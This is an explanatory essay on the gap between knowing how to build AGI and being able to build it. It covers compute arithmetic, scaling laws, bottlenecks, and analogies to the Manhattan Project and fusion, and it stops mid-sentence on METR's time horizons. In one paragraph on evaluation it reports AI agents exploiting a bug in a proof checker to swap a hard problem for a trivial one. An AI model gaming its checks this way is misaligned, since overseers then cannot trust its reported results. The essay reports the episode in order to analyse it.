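# Knowing how to build AGI and being able to build it

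## How frontier models are built and what a bottleneck is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it aims to build AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." OpenAI's traditional definition, which TIME quoted at the time, is narrower in scope than the one above but stricter about performance: a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." In a Bloomberg interview published the same day as the post, Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, NDTV reported. He admitted in the same interview that his earlier date of 2025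 had been "totally random".

Two weeks later, Altman tried to quell rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his denial ("nor have we built it") alongside a post by Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". So within one month, people at OpenAI claimed to know how to build AGI, denied having built it and conceded that they still had research problems to solve. These statements can all be true, depending on what work remained and what would count as AGI. According to *Altman* (Keegan, 2025), he admitted to Bloomberg that he had no "deep, precise answers" on how autonomous or how expert the system must be.

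OpenAI's position has since changed. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), citing an interview with TIME, reported that in August 2026 Altman expected to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said the company was about 80% of the way there, an in-house guess not based on any agreed scale. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, presenting it as the start of what International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) called an "AGI era". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". The launch materials did not show how Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, an omission that Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) discusses at length.

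### From random numbers to a working model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. A program with a fixed design, usually a type of neural network called a transformer, combines these weights with the user's text. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces of about a word or less, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

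The model's weights start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Pretraining adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The training program takes a batch of text from a very large collection, has the model predict each next token, and measures how much probability the model gave to the token that followed. The program then uses calculus to find, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would have improved the prediction. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next batch, over trillions of tokens. Whatever grammar or chemistry the model learns is stored in its weights because it helped with prediction, not because anyone entered it by hand.

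The pretrained model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a reward. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a programming exercise, of which three pass a set of tests. The training program then changes the weights to make the choices in those three more probable. This kind of reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it by checking the result, so a laboratory can repeat the exercise millions of times without paying anyone to mark the answers. But RL provides much less feedback per token than pretraining, which gives a correction at every token, whereas an RL attempt may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single pass or fail.

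Reinforcement learning (RL) used to be a small final step in training. In *From AGI to ASI*, a survey mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report that over the past year the stages after general pretraining, which use synthetic RL tasks and curated data, have begun to match and overtake it in compute use.

Then the developer freezes the weights and runs the model, a stage called inference. The program produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next. Because the weights no longer change, conversations have no lasting effect on the model. It can still adapt to material in its current input (in-context learning), and developers extend this ability by attaching search tools and stored documents. They can also use more compute per question, letting the model write out long chains of reasoning or draft many answers and pick one.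 That helps a good deal, but Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models have fairly limited room to improve this way, with performance soon leveling off as compute at this stage increases.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For pretraining there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

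The six has a simple origin. To predict from one token, the program performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so two FLOP. Working out how each weight should change costs roughly twice as much again, so four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the run achieves 40% of that. This share is called the run's utilisation, and it stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Ten thousand such chips would finish the run in about 18 days.

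Inference doesn't update the weights, so it takes only two FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for this model. The model could generate 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as many FLOP as pretraining. RL uses compute both to generate the model's attempts, at the same FLOP per token as inference, and then to train the model on them. For a 2026 model with a heavy RL stage, the rule therefore gives only the pretraining part of the total.

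Raw FLOP counts also leave out improvements in method. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic, the run above is equivalent to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. That larger figure is its effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume grows about tenfold a year.

### What more compute buys

Researchers measure pretraining by the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. A scaling law is a formula that they fit to the losses of small training runs and extend to bigger ones. In its simplest form it reads

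L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A and α are constants from the fit. E is the irreducible term. Human text is not fully predictable, and no model of any size can guess a stranger's telephone number, so some error remains however large C becomes. The second term is the part that compute can remove.

Each equal cut in reducible error takes more compute than the last. Suppose α = 0.15, an illustrative round figure close to some published fits, and the reducible error starts at 1.0. Lowering it to 0.9 takes twice the original compute, 0.8 takes 4.4 times, 0.7 takes 11 times, 0.6 takes 30 times and 0.5 takes about 100 times. Each step multiplies the compute required, and the multiplier itself gradually rises. This is why people who speak of steady progress from scaling are nearly always assuming that the resources behind it grow exponentially.

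The curve holds only when the developer enlarges the model and the training set together. A hundredfold increase in compute, split evenly, means a model ten times as large trained on ten times as many tokens, or 150 trillion in the example above. If that much text does not exist, the curve no longer describes the training run.

Genewein and colleagues note that such curves have predicted larger models of the same family remarkably well but have broken down in other settings. The harder problem is that the curves predict loss, which is not the same as ability. In a 2026 policy essay summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposes perplexity, which is another form of the loss, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds, alongside other evaluations. It describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A perplexity of seven means that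 the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. But we can't tell from a fall from seven to six which new tasks the model can do, or whether it can hold down a job for a month. Genewein and colleagues allow that exponential growth in effective compute might bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

### Three kinds of bottleneck

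A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress even when the other inputs are plentiful. Effective compute is the product of chips and algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory with half the chips and twice the efficiency can train an equally good model. A shortage of chips is still a disadvantage, but it becomes a bottleneck only when no available gain in efficiency can make up for it.

Between knowing a way to build AGI and having it, three sorts of shortage can arise.

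**A missing method** is a bottleneck when no known training procedure produces a capability, so that even a laboratory with ten times the chips could not build it. The usual candidate is lasting learning after deployment, because a deployed model's weights are frozen. Genewein and colleagues write of a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe falls short of human-level AGI, and they list continual learning among the ingredients researchers are trying to add. They expect such additions to extend the recipe, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a wholly new architecture.

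Some bottlenecks are **missing physical inputs**. Developers know the procedure but lack the chips, electricity or money to carry it out. Training data also belongs in this category, although text is hardly physical, because more of it would remove the bottleneck.

**A developer can have the method and the chips but be unable to combine them.** The method works in a small experiment, but the large run fails or is very slow. Genewein and colleagues describe one version, in which moving data between thousands of chips takes up a growing share of the time, so extra hardware adds less and less useful arithmetic.

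Whether we lack a method for building AGI or only the compute to run it depends on how much compute we assume is available. In theory, a method for general intelligence has existed for decades: search through all possible programs for those that best predict and act on the world. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximations of this method would improve indefinitely with more compute, but that the amount required very quickly becomes prohibitive. The claim that we know how to build AGI and only lack the hardware is therefore trivially true unless it specifies how much hardware.

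Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that the three kinds can be checked against. The sorting in the third column below is not theirs.

| Friction | What runs short | Kind of bottleneck | Possible remedy, according to Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality training data | Missing physical input | Synthetic data, simulation, RL; methods that need less data |
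| Economic and resource demand | Money, chips, energy, sites | Missing physical input | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, construction |
| Neural paradigm insufficient | A way to reach AGI with large neural networks | Missing method | Research, perhaps with help from AI |
| Research gets harder | Research effort per advance | Missing method, arriving more slowly | AI systems that do research |
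| Abstraction barrier | Ability to form new concepts from raw data | Missing method | Interactive learning; large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation problem | Scalable measures of general ability | Mostly a missing ability to combine | AI help in building tests and giving feedback |
| Deliberate slowdown | Nothing | None | Economic and military competition may override it |

The evaluation problem is hard to classify. RL works and there is enough compute to run it, but they produce general ability only if something can score general ability quickly and without loopholes. Genewein and colleagues recount a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap the assigned problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though some agents denounced it and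 staged a boycott. Using more compute to raise that score would have produced more cheating. The problem could equally be described as a missing method for scoring, so little should depend on how it is classified.

Their list concerns progress from AGI to superintelligence, and some entries matter more or less before AGI. The data wall and the demand for resources apply in both periods. The abstraction barrier may matter less before AGI, since Genewein and colleagues suggest it could cap a single system at about human level, which would still count as AGI. Evaluation should also be easier while human experts can still judge the work. But the growing difficulty of research is a bigger problem before AGI. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They answer that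 little more than a year of compute growth could multiply the number of artificial researchers by 18. Before AGI, that helps only to the extent that weaker systems can already do research, and even very good artificial researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) lists six of these frictions, leaving out evaluation, and argues that most of them stem from AI agents' lack of verifiable information about the real world. The paper calculates that an agent that can't retry and completes each step with probability 0.9 will finish a six-step task 53% of the time. At 0.8 per step, that falls to 26%. Real agents do retry, so these figures understate how often they succeed. But they show how a system can pass nearly every short test and still do a job poorly, which counts against it if AGI is defined by autonomous work.

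Deliberate slowdown fits none of the three kinds of bottleneck. A laboratory that holds back has the method and the machines but chooses not to use them, so neither a discovery nor more chips would end the delay. This has already happened on a small scale. In the essay that The Free Press Journal summarises, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

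## What it can mean to know how to build AGI

Someone who claims to know how to build AGI may mean only that some procedure would produce it given unlimited computation. A bolder claim is that there is a plan that identifies the tools still missing. A still bolder claim is that a method already works and will reach AGI if its trend continues. The boldest claim is that a particular organisation can complete the work. Each claim needs different evidence, and a laboratory can be right about one and wrong about a bolder one. Altman didn't specify which he meant in his January 2025 statement.

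### With unlimited computation

The purest case is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It makes exact the old idea of searching through all possible programs. At every step AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then picks an action. To do so it goes through every computer program that could be generating its surroundings and discards those that contradict what it has observed so far. Each surviving program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then scores every possible plan of action:

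score(plan) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward from following the plan if q is the true world)

AIXI sums over all programs that fit its observations so far. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and then repeats the calculation. It needs no training text and no built-in knowledge of physics or language.

AIXI is better seen as a definition of the goal than as a way to reach it, because nobody can run it. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general test can tell whether a given program will ever finish. Hutter also defined a version restricted to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, which takes roughly t × 2^l steps per decision. Even for programs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2^l is around 10^301. Unlimited computation may not be enough either. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a perverse choice of the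 programming language used to measure program length can lock AIXI into very bad behaviour.

### Rerunning evolution

Evolution is a less abstract procedure, because it has worked at least once. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that evolution's success means the problem can't be extremely hard, whatever method engineers use. The second is that engineers could repeat the process by running simulated evolution on fast enough computers.

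To estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution, Shulman and Bostrom imagine simulating all the world's nervous systems, about 10^25 neurons, over a billion years. To finish within a year, a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (The figures they list multiply out to 10^34 at the low end, but either number is far beyond the 10^16 that the fastest supercomputer of the time reached.) Engineers could need far less computation, since evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and much of its selection was for other traits, such as better immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the project is feasible.

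Their main objection to both arguments is that our own existence is a biased sample for judging how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone asking the question would still live on a planet where it had.

How much the bias matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from the people who exist. The chance of being in one of those rooms was 100% under heads and 1% under tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses with more observers. This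 multiplies the odds of tails by 100 before you look at the room number, so the final odds are even.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would outweigh any fossil evidence. Many people will find that suspicious. With self-sampling alone, we can't learn how easily intelligence evolves from the fact that we evolved, so we have to look for abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent. Octopuses have memory and use tools, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. But all these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, and whatever octopuses do may not scale up to human reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary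 record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, and should make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible. The record is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

A 2023 forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further, arguing that evolution sets an upper limit on how difficult the algorithms can be to devise, so they can't be very complicated. A commenter replied that the fact that evolution found such algorithms shows only that they are possible. The commenter's argument is stronger, because an algorithm can be short and still take an enormous search to find.

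### A plan with its missing parts listed

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a route to human-level software that requires no theory of intelligence. Engineers would copy a particular brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. They would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which neighbouring parts affect each other, but they would not need to understand why the brain as a whole thinks.

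In the first step, scanning, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image them at a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In 2008 laboratories could do this for small samples, but their methods of preserving and handling tissue probably wouldn't have worked for a whole brain, where the tolerance for damage is much lower. In the second step, translation, software corrects distortions, traces each cell from image to image, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimates how they behave. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that interpreting images was then a tighter bottleneck than producing them. The last step, simulation, needs enough memory and processing power to run the model, fast links between processors, and a simulated body and environment. Neuroscientists had realistic models of a few small circuits, such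 as the one that controls a lobster's stomach, but most of their models were far simpler than the tissue they represented.

The plan's key assumption is that at some scale the finer detail stops mattering, much as a programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a computer, and it says that emulation is infeasible if there is no such scale. In an informal poll, most experts at the authors' workshop put that scale between the firing of single neurons and the chemistry inside them. A list of missing instruments also doesn't show when emulation will be possible. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, but a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, and it did not by itself yield a working emulation.

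Sandberg and Bostrom contrast brain emulation with AI, for which they saw no clear way to measure the distance to success. This is still the main reason their roadmap is a poor model for AGI. Emulation copies something that already works, so engineers can check every part against the original. A laboratory building AGI by training has no original to check against, and it can't be sure that its list of missing parts is complete.

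### A method that works, extended

Altman's statement is probably best read as a claim about a trend. OpenAI had a method that produced better models each year, and he expected that continuing to use it, with some further research, would lead to AGI.

Early aviation shows how such a claim can fail. Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unpiloted models, including one a quarter of full size. Gautam Mukunda recounts in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac in 1903. Langley blamed the launching gear, while Mukunda blames models that did not scale. They might not have scaled because quadrupling every dimension of an aircraft increases its wing area sixteenfold but its weight about sixty-fourfold,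 so each square metre of wing has to carry four times the load.

AI developers have better evidence than Langley did, because they have fitted scaling laws across many sizes of model instead of extrapolating from one quarter-size prototype. But those laws predict a model's error on text, which is a less direct test of the goal than whether Langley's models flew.

A trend also depends on how people respond to it. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes Moore's law as partly a self-fulfilling belief, because chip makers expected the number of components to keep doubling and planned their research and investment to match. He adds that physical and social obstacles can still defeat such expectations. Training compute likewise keeps growing only as long as investors keep paying for it, so extending the trend means forecasting what investors will do as well as how the models will behave.

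### An organisation that can carry it out

Even with the right method and enough money, someone still has to do the work, and some of what they need to know isn't written down. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated, and perhaps nobody can. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

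MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability to do it could be lost. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it. The two sociologists summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and Stalin gave the work top priority, but their effort to copy the design took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took longer still, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

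The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Some evidence also points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they never had to make the material or build the device. Their paper design would have met only a few of the needs listed in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, which also include processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a state willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device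 fairly quickly.

Large training runs plausibly involve tacit knowledge too. An engineer who has seen many runs go wrong may recognise a failing one before she can explain how. But a state that steals a bomb's blueprint still has to build every bomb, while anyone who steals a trained model's weights can copy the file and run it on suitable chips. A lack of tacit knowledge could therefore slow a second laboratory that wants to train its own AGI, but it would slow one that had stolen a copy much less.

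### Whether knowing how requires being able

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can know how to do something that she can't do. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something, such as play chess, is a matter of having certain abilities and dispositions rather than knowing facts. If acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, he reasoned, that consulting could also be done well or badly, so it would require consulting another fact, and so on without end.

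Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed with Ryle in their 2001 paper *Knowing How*. They argued that you know how to do something if you know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. You also have to grasp this practically, not just as a sentence in a manual. One of their examples is a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident. She can no longer play, but it seems wrong to say that she has forgotten how. A follower of Ryle can reply that she still has the skill and has lost only the means of using it, like a pianist without a piano.

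If OpenAI lacked only chips, it would be in the pianist's position, and both camps could accept its claim to know how to build AGI. But we credit the pianist because she used to play, and no laboratory had built AGI when Altman made his claim. On Stanley and Williamson's account, knowledge also has to be true. If OpenAI's method wouldn't produce AGI, then OpenAI didn't know how to build it, however confident its staff were and however many chips they later bought.

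### From fission to the bomb

The atomic bomb went from being possible in principle to a working device in under seven years. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that uranium nuclei had split. By the spring of 1939 physicists in Paris and New York had found that each split releases more than one new neutron, which can split further nuclei, so a chain reaction was possible.

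In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls then asked how much material a bomb would need. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of uranium but escape through its surface. Volume grows faster than surface area, so above a certain mass, called the critical mass, fission produces neutrons faster than they escape. Calculating this mass requires only quantities that a laboratory can measure, such as the number of neutrons per fission. Frisch and Peierls got about half a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. This was far too low because they had overestimated how easily it splits. Better measurements corrected the error. In April 1943, Robert Serber told new arrivals at Los Alamos, the design laboratory, to expect about 60 kilograms for a bare sphere and about 15 kilograms inside a heavy shell. The modern figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms.

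By then the missing instrument was a factory that could produce material for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, didn't know which separation method would work best, so they built three kinds of plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They also built reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium, an alternative bomb material, after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

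Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
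| Heavy water, as a backup | 27 | 1% |

He estimates that about 80% of the spending went on the plants that made the bomb material and only 4% on Los Alamos. He argues that Germany's physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, stressed the role of industry when he testified to Congress in 1945. He said the project had needed its scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

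Work that accounts for a small share of a project's cost can still account for much of its difficulty. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1944 its physicists learned that plutonium from reactors emitted so many stray neutrons that their simplest design, which fired one piece into another, would go off too early and fizzle. They had to develop a new design, which used explosives to squeeze a plutonium sphere, and they tested it on 16 July 1945. If they had failed, the plutonium from Hanford would have been useless for a bomb.

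Mukunda uses Wellerstein's shares to argue that intelligence alone won't give AI unlimited power, because other inputs run short. Someone who believes that AGI is now mostly a matter of building data centres could take encouragement from the same shares. By Mukunda's figures, four American companies expect to spend roughly $760 billion on capital projects this year. But the Manhattan Project's managers were building plants to meet a requirement, in kilograms of fissile material, that physicists had worked out before the plants delivered. AI companies have no comparable theory for calculating how many FLOP an AGI requires. The critical mass is also a sharp threshold, and everyone present at the desert test could see that the bomb worked, whereas the people who build AI models disagree about whether they have already reached AGI.

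### Fusion power

Controlled fusion began with advantages that AGI lacks. The hydrogen bomb had released fusion energy on a large scale by 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out that a power reactor would need a plasma, or very hot electrically charged gas, that is dense enough and holds its heat for long enough. Researchers now multiply density, temperature and confinement time. For the fuel that is easiest to fuse, the product must reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

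They had a target and also a trend, since successive machines raised the product by several orders of magnitude from the 1960s to the 1990s. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant has yet supplied net electricity.

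Lawson's condition specifies how well a plasma must hold its heat, but not how to achieve this. Plasmas turned out to be turbulent and unstable in ways that physicists discovered largely by building machines, and the next machine on the trend had to be much bigger and more expensive. Lack of money was also part of the problem. American planners warned in 1976 that at the lowest level of funding they considered, a fusion reactor might never be built, and later budgets fell below that level.

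Fusion shows that a known target and a good trend don't guarantee a working device on schedule. AGI developers are worse off in that they have no agreed number to reach, but they have two advantages. An experimental reactor earns nothing until it beats other sources of electricity, whereas AI companies sell each model and can put the revenue into the next. They also find out sooner when they are wrong. The members of ITER, an international reactor project, agreed to build it in 2006, and under the schedule announced in 2024 it will not start running on full fusion fuel until 2039. An AI laboratory can usually start another training run within the year.

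## The view that the method is known and the rest is scale

The fullest public case that developers already know how to build AGI comes from one of Altman's rivals. Dario Amodei worked on OpenAI's early language models and now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked him in February 2026 what AI companies were now scaling. Amodei answered with a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 and still held, the Big Blob of Compute. It holds that clever techniques matter little, and that progress depends on seven things:

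1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which must also cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning an RL reward
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a very large network stable during training

The list includes no theory of reasoning and no special design for memory or planning. But by Amodei's account, a laboratory with unlimited compute would still fail if its data were narrow or if it could not score the work it cared about.

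Amodei calls this basically the same hypothesis that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later published in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Many chess researchers tried to encode what people understand about the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each case, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

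This history is a good reason to bet on general methods, but it doesn't show that we already have the right one. Go programs needed to learn how to judge a position through self-play, as well as search faster. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model pretrained on human writing is arguably the second kind. Patel notes that Sutton is now sceptical of language models.

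### From past gains to AGI

Amodei's argument starts from the premise that pretraining has improved predictably with scale. This premise has the most public support, because researchers have published many scaling laws. His further claim that pretraining still brings gains at Anthropic depends on the company's own results. OpenAI later published data, in November 2026, on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #196*.

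He then argues that RL now scales in the same way. The gains are log-linear:

score = a + b × log₁₀(amount of RL training)

If ten times as much training raised a model's score from 40% to 55%, the next tenfold increase would raise it to 70%. Amodei said that other companies had published such results for mathematics contests, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. His argument depends on the results from that wider range of tasks, which are unpublished. A contest score can't rise above 100%, and steady gains on one contest are weak evidence of similar gains on other work. Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL.

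This view depends most on the premise that broad training generalises. Amodei saw this happen between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a fairly small collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. It trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks RL is at a similar point, having moved from contest mathematics to code and now to many other tasks. On this view, developers who build training tasks around office software are broadening the data until the model generalises, so they don't have to cover every skill. He says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them,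 but this too rests on unpublished data.

Even if all three premises are true, scaling the current method will produce AGI only if broad training produces the missing abilities and compute and data don't run out first. Amodei said only that pretraining, RL and in-context learning "may just be enough", and that even without continual learning they would get at least a large part of the way there.

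The evidence on generalisation since then is mixed. Models have done best where a computer can check the answer. Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a formal language that a program can verify. Models do less well where success takes judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Amodei had described this outcome in February as the way he could be wrong, with models mastering everything checkable but generalising only partly to the rest.

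Checkability can't explain all of the unevenness, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's agents worked on real research tasks on their own, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models. Such code is much easier to test than most office work.

It is also unclear whether cleverness matters as little in practice as this view implies. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people. Amodei could reply that such ideas mostly help a laboratory get more out of the seven inputs. That may be right, but if each generation needs new ideas, "the rest is scale" leaves out a lot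 of research.

In the only close outside examination of the unpublished evidence, METR spent months studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for its conclusions.

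### Amodei's probabilities

Amodei's forecasts are about a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use the same software interfaces as people who do digital work, and can interact with the physical world. AGI only has to match humans across most cognitive work, so it could arrive sooner.

He told Patel he was 90% confident that this would happen within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half reflected his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He had no such doubt about coding, and expected models to do it end to end within one or two years. Later in the interview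 he gave the ten-year forecast as "99%, 95%", although he had earlier called 90% about as certain as anyone could be.

His shorter forecast was much less confident. He described it as a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the wait would be one to two years, or perhaps one to three. That means some time between early 2027 and early 2029. (He buys data centres more cautiously than this might suggest, because revenue could lag behind capability.)

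Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do can miss how much work those systems will automate. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks the prediction was right, but says he had expected a system that good to automate large parts of white-collar work, which it hadn't.

### METR's time horizons

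The best-known trend behind the scaling view is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve:

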